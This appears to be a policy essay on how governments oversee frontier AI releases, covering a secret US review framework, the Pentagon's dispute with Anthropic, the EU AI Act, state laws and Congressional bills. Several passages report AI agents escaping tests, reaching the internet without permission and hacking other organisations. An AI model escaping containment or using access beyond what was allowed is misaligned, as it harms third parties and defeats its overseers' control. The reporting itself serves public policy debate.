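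A voluntary system can also become compulsory without any threat. hightechir, in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, points out that the benchmark is secret, so a developer has to go to the government to find out whether its model is covered. Officials also help choose the trusted partners, which makes taking part a commercial advantage. These incentives would remain even if a future administration promised never again to use export controls against a model. The essay also allows for the opposite outcome, in which the framework becomes irrelevant because nothing forces companies to follow it.

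"Licensing" seems a fair description of the government's power in June 2026, but the procedure lacked the safeguards of a real licensing system. A company that applies for a licence knows what to submit, gets a decision and can challenge a refusal. OpenAI got a request, a warning from Lutnick and eventually an approval that the White House denied giving.

### Five things a developer should be able to find out

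In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), AI policy consultant Michelle De Mooy writes more about how to fix the review than about what to call it. She concedes that a security review before release is reasonable, since governments have long reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses, but she objects to a review that depends on relationships and discretion.

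De Mooy first asks what makes a model covered. Export rules for encryption long included published thresholds, such as key length in bits, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. Officials could do the same for AI by publishing the kinds of ability that trigger a review and keeping the tests classified. She is wary of using training computation alone as the trigger, because later training can make a model far more capable without crossing the threshold.

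De Mooy then asks how long a review can last. The GPT-5.6 episode left it unclear when the 30-day period begins, what would justify extending it and what happens when it ends. She proposes a fixed maximum, after which the developer can release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why. In a truly voluntary review, a developer could release its model at any time, so this rule has a purpose only if companies feel unable to act without an answer.

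The remaining questions are who chooses the organisations with early access, how a developer can challenge a decision, and what the public will learn. About 100 organisations had early access by August, but officials had not published criteria for choosing them. De Mooy wants written reasons for each decision and an appeal to a different authority. De Mooy also wants yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, for how long and with what results. None of these measures would reveal how to attack a computer system.

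### The case for an informal start

A columnist at Semafor defended the administration by arguing that there was not yet much to hide. The columnist compared AI to aviation in the 1920s, which was dangerous and took decades of research and regulation to make safe. Nobody can certify an AI model as safe today, so a detailed public standard might give false comfort. On this view, the review is useful mainly for giving the government a head start in learning what a new model can do. Some of that knowledge concerns cyberattack and cyberdefence, which any government would want to keep private.

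The defence's point about the early stage of the science is persuasive. In June, officials faced models whose abilities had changed within months, and fixed rules written in the spring might have been obsolete by the summer. The informal process also let OpenAI send experts to answer questions and release its model in two weeks, which might not have been possible under a formal agency procedure.

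It is less persuasive about secrecy. People learned from early air crashes partly because the crashes happened in public. The government can also publish a rule it expects to change, then publish the change. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another critic on the right, told Mitchell there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* adds that a review is supposed to give the public a second opinion on a developer's safety claims. It cannot do that if the public doesn't know who the reviewers are or what they checked.

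### Who gains from the secrecy

In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers, as Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Officials had mostly left smaller companies and developers of open models out of the briefings, while three of the leading companies had commented on drafts of the rules.

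A small developer may not notice the difference until it builds a model that might cross the threshold. OpenAI knows whom to call, what security the government expects and roughly how long to allow. The small company has to learn all this while its investors and customers wait, or it may decide not to submit the model because it does not know what it would be agreeing to. Semafor reported that people in the industry were already worried about companies opting out for this reason.

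Secrecy also affects companies that only use the models. A security firm on the approved list can start finding flaws for its clients two weeks before an unlisted competitor. The Just Security article quotes lawyers at A&O Shearman advising companies to engage "proactively" with agencies to become trusted partners. This is sensible advice for clients, and it suggests that access to officials has become commercially valuable.

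The framework also has drawbacks for the large developers. Officials delay their launches, which OpenAI complained about, while companies with less advanced models appear likely to fall outside the framework and avoid the high-security storage, access logs and weeks of meetings. On balance the large developers probably still gain, because a predictable two-week delay matters less to them than an unpredictable one would to a newcomer. Publishing the entry criteria, the timetable and the rules for choosing partners would remove much of that advantage, even if the NSA kept every test secret.

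## The Pentagon's contract terms and its dispute with Anthropic

The federal government also buys AI models, and like any large customer it can set terms when it buys. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to every use except mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a person making the decision. When Anthropic refused to drop these exceptions, the Pentagon took its business elsewhere and told its other suppliers to stop using Claude.

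### Two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The next year the Pentagon got a separate version, Claude Gov, with looser terms than the public one. The Pentagon could use it for offensive hacking and foreign intelligence analysis, but the terms always ruled out the two disputed uses. These limits caused no trouble at first. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

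That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. The Pentagon asked to use Claude "for all lawful uses", and Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two exceptions. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services, including those with other suppliers.

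Dario Amodei defended the two exceptions on different grounds. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. Anthropic might drop that objection as its models improve. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. An agency might lawfully hold millions of records about Americans but have too few analysts to read them. A model could combine those records into a profile of each person without anyone breaking the law, so this objection grows stronger as models improve.

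Anthropic had almost no way to enforce either exception. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so it might never have found out if officials ignored the terms. It also could not change or shut down a model it had delivered. A lawyer or an officer inside the Pentagon could still have cited the terms when objecting to a plan.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk implies that Claude is too risky to use, while compelling the company to supply it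 implies that the Pentagon can't do without it.

On 26 February Amodei publicly refused. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing up to six months for departments that depended on it. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the supply-chain designation. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute gave Hegseth the power to impose such a ban.

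### What the designation does

Anthropic received the formal letters on 4 March. They relied on two laws with similar purposes but different wording, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
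| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Judge set the designation aside in August 2026 | Judges upheld it in September 2026, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing |

The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. It also barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, though the formal designation left contractors free to use Claude for other customers. Many were unsure which uses were allowed. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the government's actions, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence.

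It was strange to apply these powers to an American company over a contract dispute. In its 2012 instructions for the older law, the Pentagon described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Lawfare, a website on national security law, found only one publicly reported use of either power before this. A department that dislikes a supplier's terms can normally buy from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company's model.

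### The judgment in California

Anthropic filed both challenges on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's order and the Section 3252 designation on 26 March. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that she made that relief permanent five months later and refused the government a short delay.

Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional right to free speech by punishing it for criticising the government, and had given the company no chance to respond first. She also ruled that Section 3252 covers covert acts such as hidden malicious code. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and argued for them in writing.

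The government's evidence for the designation was thin, consisting only of a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote the memo, although the Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence chief. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it could not do this, the government argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. But the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

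Michael had also written that the risk grew when Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it would have made the same decision if Anthropic had refused in private. That is possible, since a supplier's refusal would worry military planners even if it were never reported. But the same restrictions had applied for two years, and Lin found no sign that anyone at the Pentagon had treated them as a security risk before the dispute became public.

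Her judgment left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier or to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

### The appeals court in Washington

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The United States was at war with Iran, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing court control over the military's AI supply against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June. The court upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one.

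The case depended mostly on the word "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, reasoned that Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and so manipulates how the product works. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes him calling this not just a risk but a "certainty". Katsas accepted that the company had "noble intentions", but ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports his view that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because the law in her case refers to an adversary and the law in this case does not.

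The two courts also considered different kinds of restriction. Lin focused on contract terms, which Anthropic could not enforce once it had delivered the model. The majority focused on refusals that Anthropic trains into Claude, which stay in the model wherever it runs. In an emergency, a commander could break a contract and argue about it later, but would have no similar way around a refusal by the model. This is a real operational problem, but the Pentagon could test for such refusals before installing the model.

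Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Anthropic made a similar argument in its 13 October petition for a rehearing by the panel or the full court. It said the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", as CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports.

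This may overstate the ruling, since the defence secretary must also find that an exclusion is necessary and that milder measures would not work. But those findings are a weak limit unless courts examine them closely. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says in its petition that the majority excused the Pentagon's procedural failings because a hearing beforehand would not have changed Hegseth's mind. Lin had refused to make that assumption about the designation in her case. The Pentagon's claim of urgency was also odd, because it planned to keep using Claude for up to six months.

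The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, and the court had apparently not ruled by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those three cases don't show how often it declines to do so. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' Pentagon work, but other federal agencies can still use Claude.

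### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on the day the talks with Anthropic collapsed. In a memo to staff that soon leaked, Amodei called the "safety layer" OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater", and much of what they had said about it "just straight up lies". OpenAI was a rival that had just won business Amodei had lost, so his description is weak evidence of what the agreement contains.

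It is still unclear how much such an agreement can restrict the Pentagon. Hegseth's January order requires every Pentagon AI contract to allow any lawful use. If OpenAI's contract follows that order, a promise not to conduct illegal surveillance adds little, because the law already forbids it. Such a promise would not cover the case that worried Amodei, in which surveillance is legal because Congress has not caught up with the technology. Officials could also do more under the same contract if the law became looser. Unless the contract gave OpenAI a say in what counts as lawful, the Pentagon's own lawyers would presumably decide.

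A technical safeguard could restrict the Pentagon more than a contract clause that repeats the law, because a model that refuses to choose targets will refuse even if the contract permits it. But the D.C. Circuit later treated this kind of built-in restriction as manipulation. Under the majority's reading, an effective safety layer could expose OpenAI to the same designation as Anthropic, if the Pentagon wanted to impose it. Some people at OpenAI seem to have seen the danger. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

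### Elected officials or suppliers

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* summarises the brief's argument that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. In the institute's view, a supplier that can withhold or alter an important technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage. Voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president. If every supplier set its own limits, an officer planning an operation would also have to know which company's model allowed which step.

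The Pentagon pointed to two incidents. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. An Anthropic executive also asked another supplier what part Claude had played in a military operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Having to call Anthropic would be a serious problem in a fast-moving attack. The question about the operation seems minor, since Anthropic took no action and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

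Amodei agreed that the military, rather than private companies, makes military decisions. In NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he describes the exceptions as limits on "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". His position on weapons resembles a manufacturer's warning that a product will fail under certain conditions, which the manufacturer is well placed to know. His position on surveillance was a political judgment, which is harder for a supplier to justify. The best defence is that somebody has to object while the law is out of date, and few others can, because the people under surveillance may not know about it and Congress may take years to act. A company that refuses to supply the tool at least forces the government to argue for the use in public.

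The case for elected control explains why the Pentagon should not have to accept a supplier's terms. It is a much weaker justification for what the Pentagon did next, because officials would have kept control of military decisions just as well by refusing to buy Claude.

Funders have often attached conditions to research money to make scientists more careful, but the Pentagon would give a company money only if it removed a restraint. The contract gave the Pentagon limited leverage, since Anthropic could afford to lose $200 million over two years. The threat to its business with other customers was much larger, and Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A company with less money or fewer customers outside government would probably have signed.

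Refusal is also a weak check when another company will supply the same thing. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI's deal came three days later. A developer well ahead of its rivals is harder to replace. In April, with the dispute still in court, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos. Such a lead would make a company's refusal more effective, but it would also make the Pentagon's complaint about a private veto more serious. Congress could settle the two exceptions by passing legal limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that apply no matter which company supplies the model.

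## What legislation lets regulators demand or stop

A law can cover every developer that sells in a market, including those unwilling to cooperate, whereas the Pentagon could set terms only for companies that wanted its business. How much control a law gives officials over a release depends on whether it lets a public body find out about a model beforehand, examine it, and stop its release.

| Law | Can officials find out before release? | Can they examine the model? | Can they stop the release? |
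|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, usually during training | Yes | They can restrict or withdraw a model, but a developer needs no approval to launch |
| California's SB 53 | Partly, through summaries about internal use | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Partly, much as in California | No | No |
| China's registration rules | Yes, for services offered to the public | Yes | Yes |

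### The European Commission's powers

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties. These include notifying the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The duty to notify applies to models still in development, as the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the Commission may hear of a model months before customers do. But the developer doesn't have to wait for a reply before continuing training or launching the model.

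The developer must also assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can demand documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model itself, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that an evaluation can include access to source code. No American agency has a comparable legal right, and CAISI sees models only because developers agree to show them.

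The Commission can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales of the model in the EU, or withdraw it. The law calls these requests, but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

The European Commission has a good deal of discretion over its strongest measure, having a model restricted or withdrawn. According to the text in its *Article 93*, the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" from an evaluation before it can require steps to reduce a systemic risk. Restricting or withdrawing a model is subject only to the general condition that a request must be "necessary and appropriate".

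Outside experts can also prompt an investigation. The European Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts in June, according to its announcement *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel cannot order anything itself, but it can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The office can then evaluate the model.

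### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. It asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor models already on sale. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been "very cooperative" until then.

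The office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had hacked other organisations during tests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 November the office sent more questions, including how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had filed reports but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

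According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. A duty to report works only if the company notices the incident and decides that it must be reported. Virkkunen said that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

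In December the European Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly for that month or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson said it had so far "only sent requests for information". The Commission had therefore used its power to request information from the two companies, but not yet its power to restrict their models.

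Practical obstacles may keep the EU from using its stronger powers quickly. The AI Office has about 125 staff, which Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the law, thinks is far too few. Most leading developers are American, and President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target US companies. The Commission also needed months to get access to Anthropic's Mythos for testing after the American export controls in June, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. An EU official said the same could happen again. Losing the European market is also a weaker threat to a developer that doesn't sell the model there, or whose own government won't let it.

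### Whether the AI Act covers testing

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, argue that this leaves Europeans unprotected against accidents during tests. The Commission disagrees, and told Soares that developers' duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

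Neither reading fits the whole law well. The law requires notification during training, which would make no sense if it ignored everything before a launch. But the exemption explicitly mentions testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, also told Soares that the AI Act is built like product legislation, around the moment a company puts something on the market. Gori sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

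The exemption matters most for models like the prototype in the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI never meant to sell. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that it could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could then fault OpenAI's precautions without having to show that the prototype was a product, but it is unclear whether this approach would let it halt the next risky test.

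### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its requirements apply only to those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by its release day, including a summary of their risk assessments and the role of any outside testers in them. Officials may therefore learn of a launch at the same time as the public.

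Regulators may learn something earlier from the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, but a company could train a model, use it internally and release it between two summaries.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach was serious but hurt nobody, so OpenAI could argue that it did not qualify. That may be one reason California's attorney general based the November lawsuit on older laws.

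SB 53 also protects safety employees who report a serious danger, whether to state or federal authorities or to managers who can act on it. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report. These measures could matter a good deal for unreleased models, which often only employees know about. But a channel is useful only if people recognise what they have seen. At OpenAI, staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission weeks before the company's leaders understood the problem.

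SB 53 does not let any official examine a model or block a release. The attorney general can seek a fine if a developer breaks its own framework, but not if the framework is too weak. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

### What New York's RAISE Act lost

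New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025, in the RAISE Act. It would have barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The bill would not have required official approval before release, but the state's attorney general could have gone to court over a model already judged too dangerous to sell.

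Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the condition that the legislature rewrite it to resemble California's law. The rewrite removed the ban and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The bill had covered companies that spent more than $100 million on computing for training, but the final law uses California's $500 million revenue test instead. A new company with rich backers could spend heavily on a frontier model before it had much revenue, so this change could leave out the kind of developer regulators know least about.

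New York's final law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, a stricter deadline than California's. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The law's duties cover internal use as well as release, but it has no whistleblower protections of its own like those in California's SB 53.

A company that publishes a poor framework, follows it faithfully and releases a dangerous model could therefore comply with both states' laws. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues more broadly in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law or proposal at the time required a developer's safety practices to be good enough for the risks.

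### China's approval system

China is the clearest example of a government that decides whether an AI system can be released. Since August 2023, a company there has had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered.

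*Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) describes how China turned a registry into a licensing system. Officials first designed the registry for services already in use, then began to withhold approval until a model satisfied them on safety and "core socialist values". Loesel works for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes government review before release, but there is no serious dispute that a Chinese company cannot lawfully launch a public chatbot without the regulator's acceptance.

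The regulator's priorities are clear from its tests. A 2024 technical standard calls for developers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Testers draw 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The first category of unacceptable content covers threats to state power and to socialist values. Other categories include discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and privacy. A model could score well on this test and still be very good at hacking.

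The registration rules also exempt companies and research institutes that use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer could therefore use a powerful model internally without this approval, much as an American one can. The rules let officials block a public release, but officials apply this power mainly to what the public can read.

Loesel warns that a checkpoint created for one purpose in the United States can later be used for others. An administration might first ask for safeguards against cyberweapons and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. China's experience shows that this can happen, although its government already controlled the press and the internet. An American agency would face courts, elections and hostile newspapers. Those checks work better if the law specifies exactly what officials may test for.

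### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the two most detailed federal proposals of 2026. They released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Both proposals rely on private auditors, called independent verification organisations, that the government would license and developers would pay.

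Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. The secretary could then issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton (2026) summarises these provisions in *Check Before Launch* and finds that neither proposal requires an auditor or an official to decide, before every launch, whether the model should go ahead. A model would reach the public by default unless an auditor raised an alarm.

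The FRONTIER Act would be a large change. It would give the commerce secretary a clear power to suspend a model, something Howard Lutnick had to stretch export law to do in June. It would also cover unreleased prototypes, which a review of launches misses, and tie the suspension order to an auditor's finding. But a political appointee would still make the final decision, and the auditor would still depend on developers for its income.

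A company can usually challenge an agency's order in federal court unless Congress says otherwise. That right may not help much, since Commerce lifted its controls on Anthropic's models before a court had ruled on them. A useful appeals process would need to set deadlines for both the judge and the company.

Lawmakers also proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which Soares describes as giving developers a way to suspend or shut down a model that poses severe risks. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it addresses whether a company can turn a model off once somebody has decided that it should. Companies can already turn off hosted models, as Anthropic showed in June. A switch would help more with agents spread across many machines during a test, but it would not help with published weights.

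None of these proposals had become law by early December. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to surveys cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The FRONTIER Act has a sponsor from each party, which should help, but it would still face the Senate filibuster and a possible veto.

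### Mandatory testing, with or without a veto

In his memo for Third Way, a centrist think tank, Mike Sexton calls for a stronger law than Obernolte and Trahan propose. It would bar the release of any frontier model that had not passed an independent review. Sexton compares this with the rules for cars, medicines and nuclear power. He argues that the alternative is the arrangement of June 2026, in which a decision could depend on a developer's relationship with the White House.

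He writes that the aim is not "to hand the government a standing veto", because it already has one. This is a little confusing, since a review that can keep a model off the market is also a veto. He seems to think the difference is that officials would have to apply the same published process to everyone. He also wants any decision to block a model to be time-limited and, where possible, reversible.

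Sexton leaves open who would do the testing. CAISI could easily use classified information, but government agencies can be slow and a president could interfere. Private auditors might work faster and with less political interference, but they would have trouble getting classified material and might be lenient with the companies that pay them. Either way, he thinks CAISI needs at least $100 million a year, compared with about $15 million now.

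OpenAI also wants compulsory testing, but without a veto. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which the company published on 2 June 2026, proposes that the most capable models undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once the centre has enough staff and expertise. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and how it had responded. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

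OpenAI's proposal would tell the public much more than the voluntary federal review does, but it would give officials much less power. OpenAI would have had to publish the reviewers' findings on GPT-5.6, which are still secret. However, the White House could not have used the evaluation to hold the model back for 13 days. Publication would put some pressure on developers, because releasing a model against CAISI's written advice would look reckless if anything went wrong. That pressure would be weakest on a company whose rival was about to launch.

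The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that the deadline makes the plan's strength depend on CAISI's resources. An underfunded centre would miss deadlines, and companies would release models untested. A company that disliked the reviews would also have a reason to lobby against the centre's budget.

OpenAI wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. There is a reasonable argument for one national standard, since a model sold over the internet is available in every state and three sets of reports add cost without necessarily adding safety. But Congress can override state laws quickly, and the methods for measuring risks such as loss of control do not exist yet. The institute warns that the country could lose the state rules before the federal ones work.

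Americans for Responsible Innovation would support a federal law overriding state laws only if it set binding safety standards, required testing and gave officials a clear procedure for stopping a dangerous model. OpenAI's plan would not meet these conditions because CAISI could not stop a model. Anthropic's competing framework, published eight days later, comes closer because it would let the government block or reverse a release.

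### Free speech, authority and procedure

An American system requiring approval to release models would also have to withstand legal challenges. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine the likely ones and conclude that such a system could be lawful if Congress designed it carefully.

The first challenge would rest on the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, which the government treated as a weapon needing an export licence. A district court agreed with him that software could be speech. On appeal, judges distinguished source code, which people read, from the machine-readable code that runs on a computer. The case ended without a Supreme Court ruling, and it does not bind later courts.

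Mark and Scher infer that the algorithms behind a model are probably protected speech but that its weights probably are not. People don't read a model's billions of weights to learn what the author thinks. The text that people write with a model's help is probably protected, so a ban on access could restrict users' speech even if the weights are not protected. No court has settled these questions for a frontier model, so courts could still disagree with any of these conclusions.

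If free-speech protection applies, a licensing rule would be a prior restraint, meaning the government stops speech before it happens. Courts are very suspicious of such rules but have allowed some with strict procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and go to court if they wanted a ban, and required the court to rule promptly. A release law modelled on that case would put the burden of justifying a ban on the government. The June export order against Anthropic had none of these safeguards.

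A law that restricts model releases would be easier to defend than one that restricts research or classifies the ideas behind the models. Mark and Scher think the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat before it could stop scientists from publishing.

The next obstacle is the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency takes on a matter of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher think Congress would therefore have to pass a new law, because a president could not create a lasting approval system by executive order. Executive Order 14409 avoids the problem by calling its review voluntary. The more the review works like a licence in practice, the more vulnerable it would be to a legal challenge from a developer, although developers have so far preferred to cooperate.

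Slow rulemaking may be a harder problem than a lack of legal authority. Agencies usually have to publish a draft rule, collect comments and answer them before the rule takes effect. This process often takes more than a year, while leading developers release new models every few months. Congress could write the main standard into the law and let the agency update the technical tests quickly, but a very flexible rule gives companies less notice of what they must do.

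Companies also have a right to fair treatment before the government takes away something they are legally entitled to. Mark and Scher think this right poses little risk to a well-written law if it specifies when a developer's entitlement begins. Officials can get even the basics wrong, as Judge Rita Lin found in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. A law that required notice and a quick hearing would protect developers and make officials' decisions more likely to hold up in court.

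### How much regulation has delayed launches

Opponents of these laws say they keep useful models from the public. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), tests part of that claim. The researchers examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026 to see whether each reached the EU or Britain later than the United States, or not at all.

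Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in Britain. Meta did so most often, with about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in Britain. The researchers found 68 such cases across the two markets and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation.

The main obstacle was data protection law, especially uncertainty about training on personal data. The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act or any other regulation had delayed a release. Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, and the researchers suggest that the EU had more delays because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to AI. If so, companies may find a strict rule easier to deal with than an unclear one.

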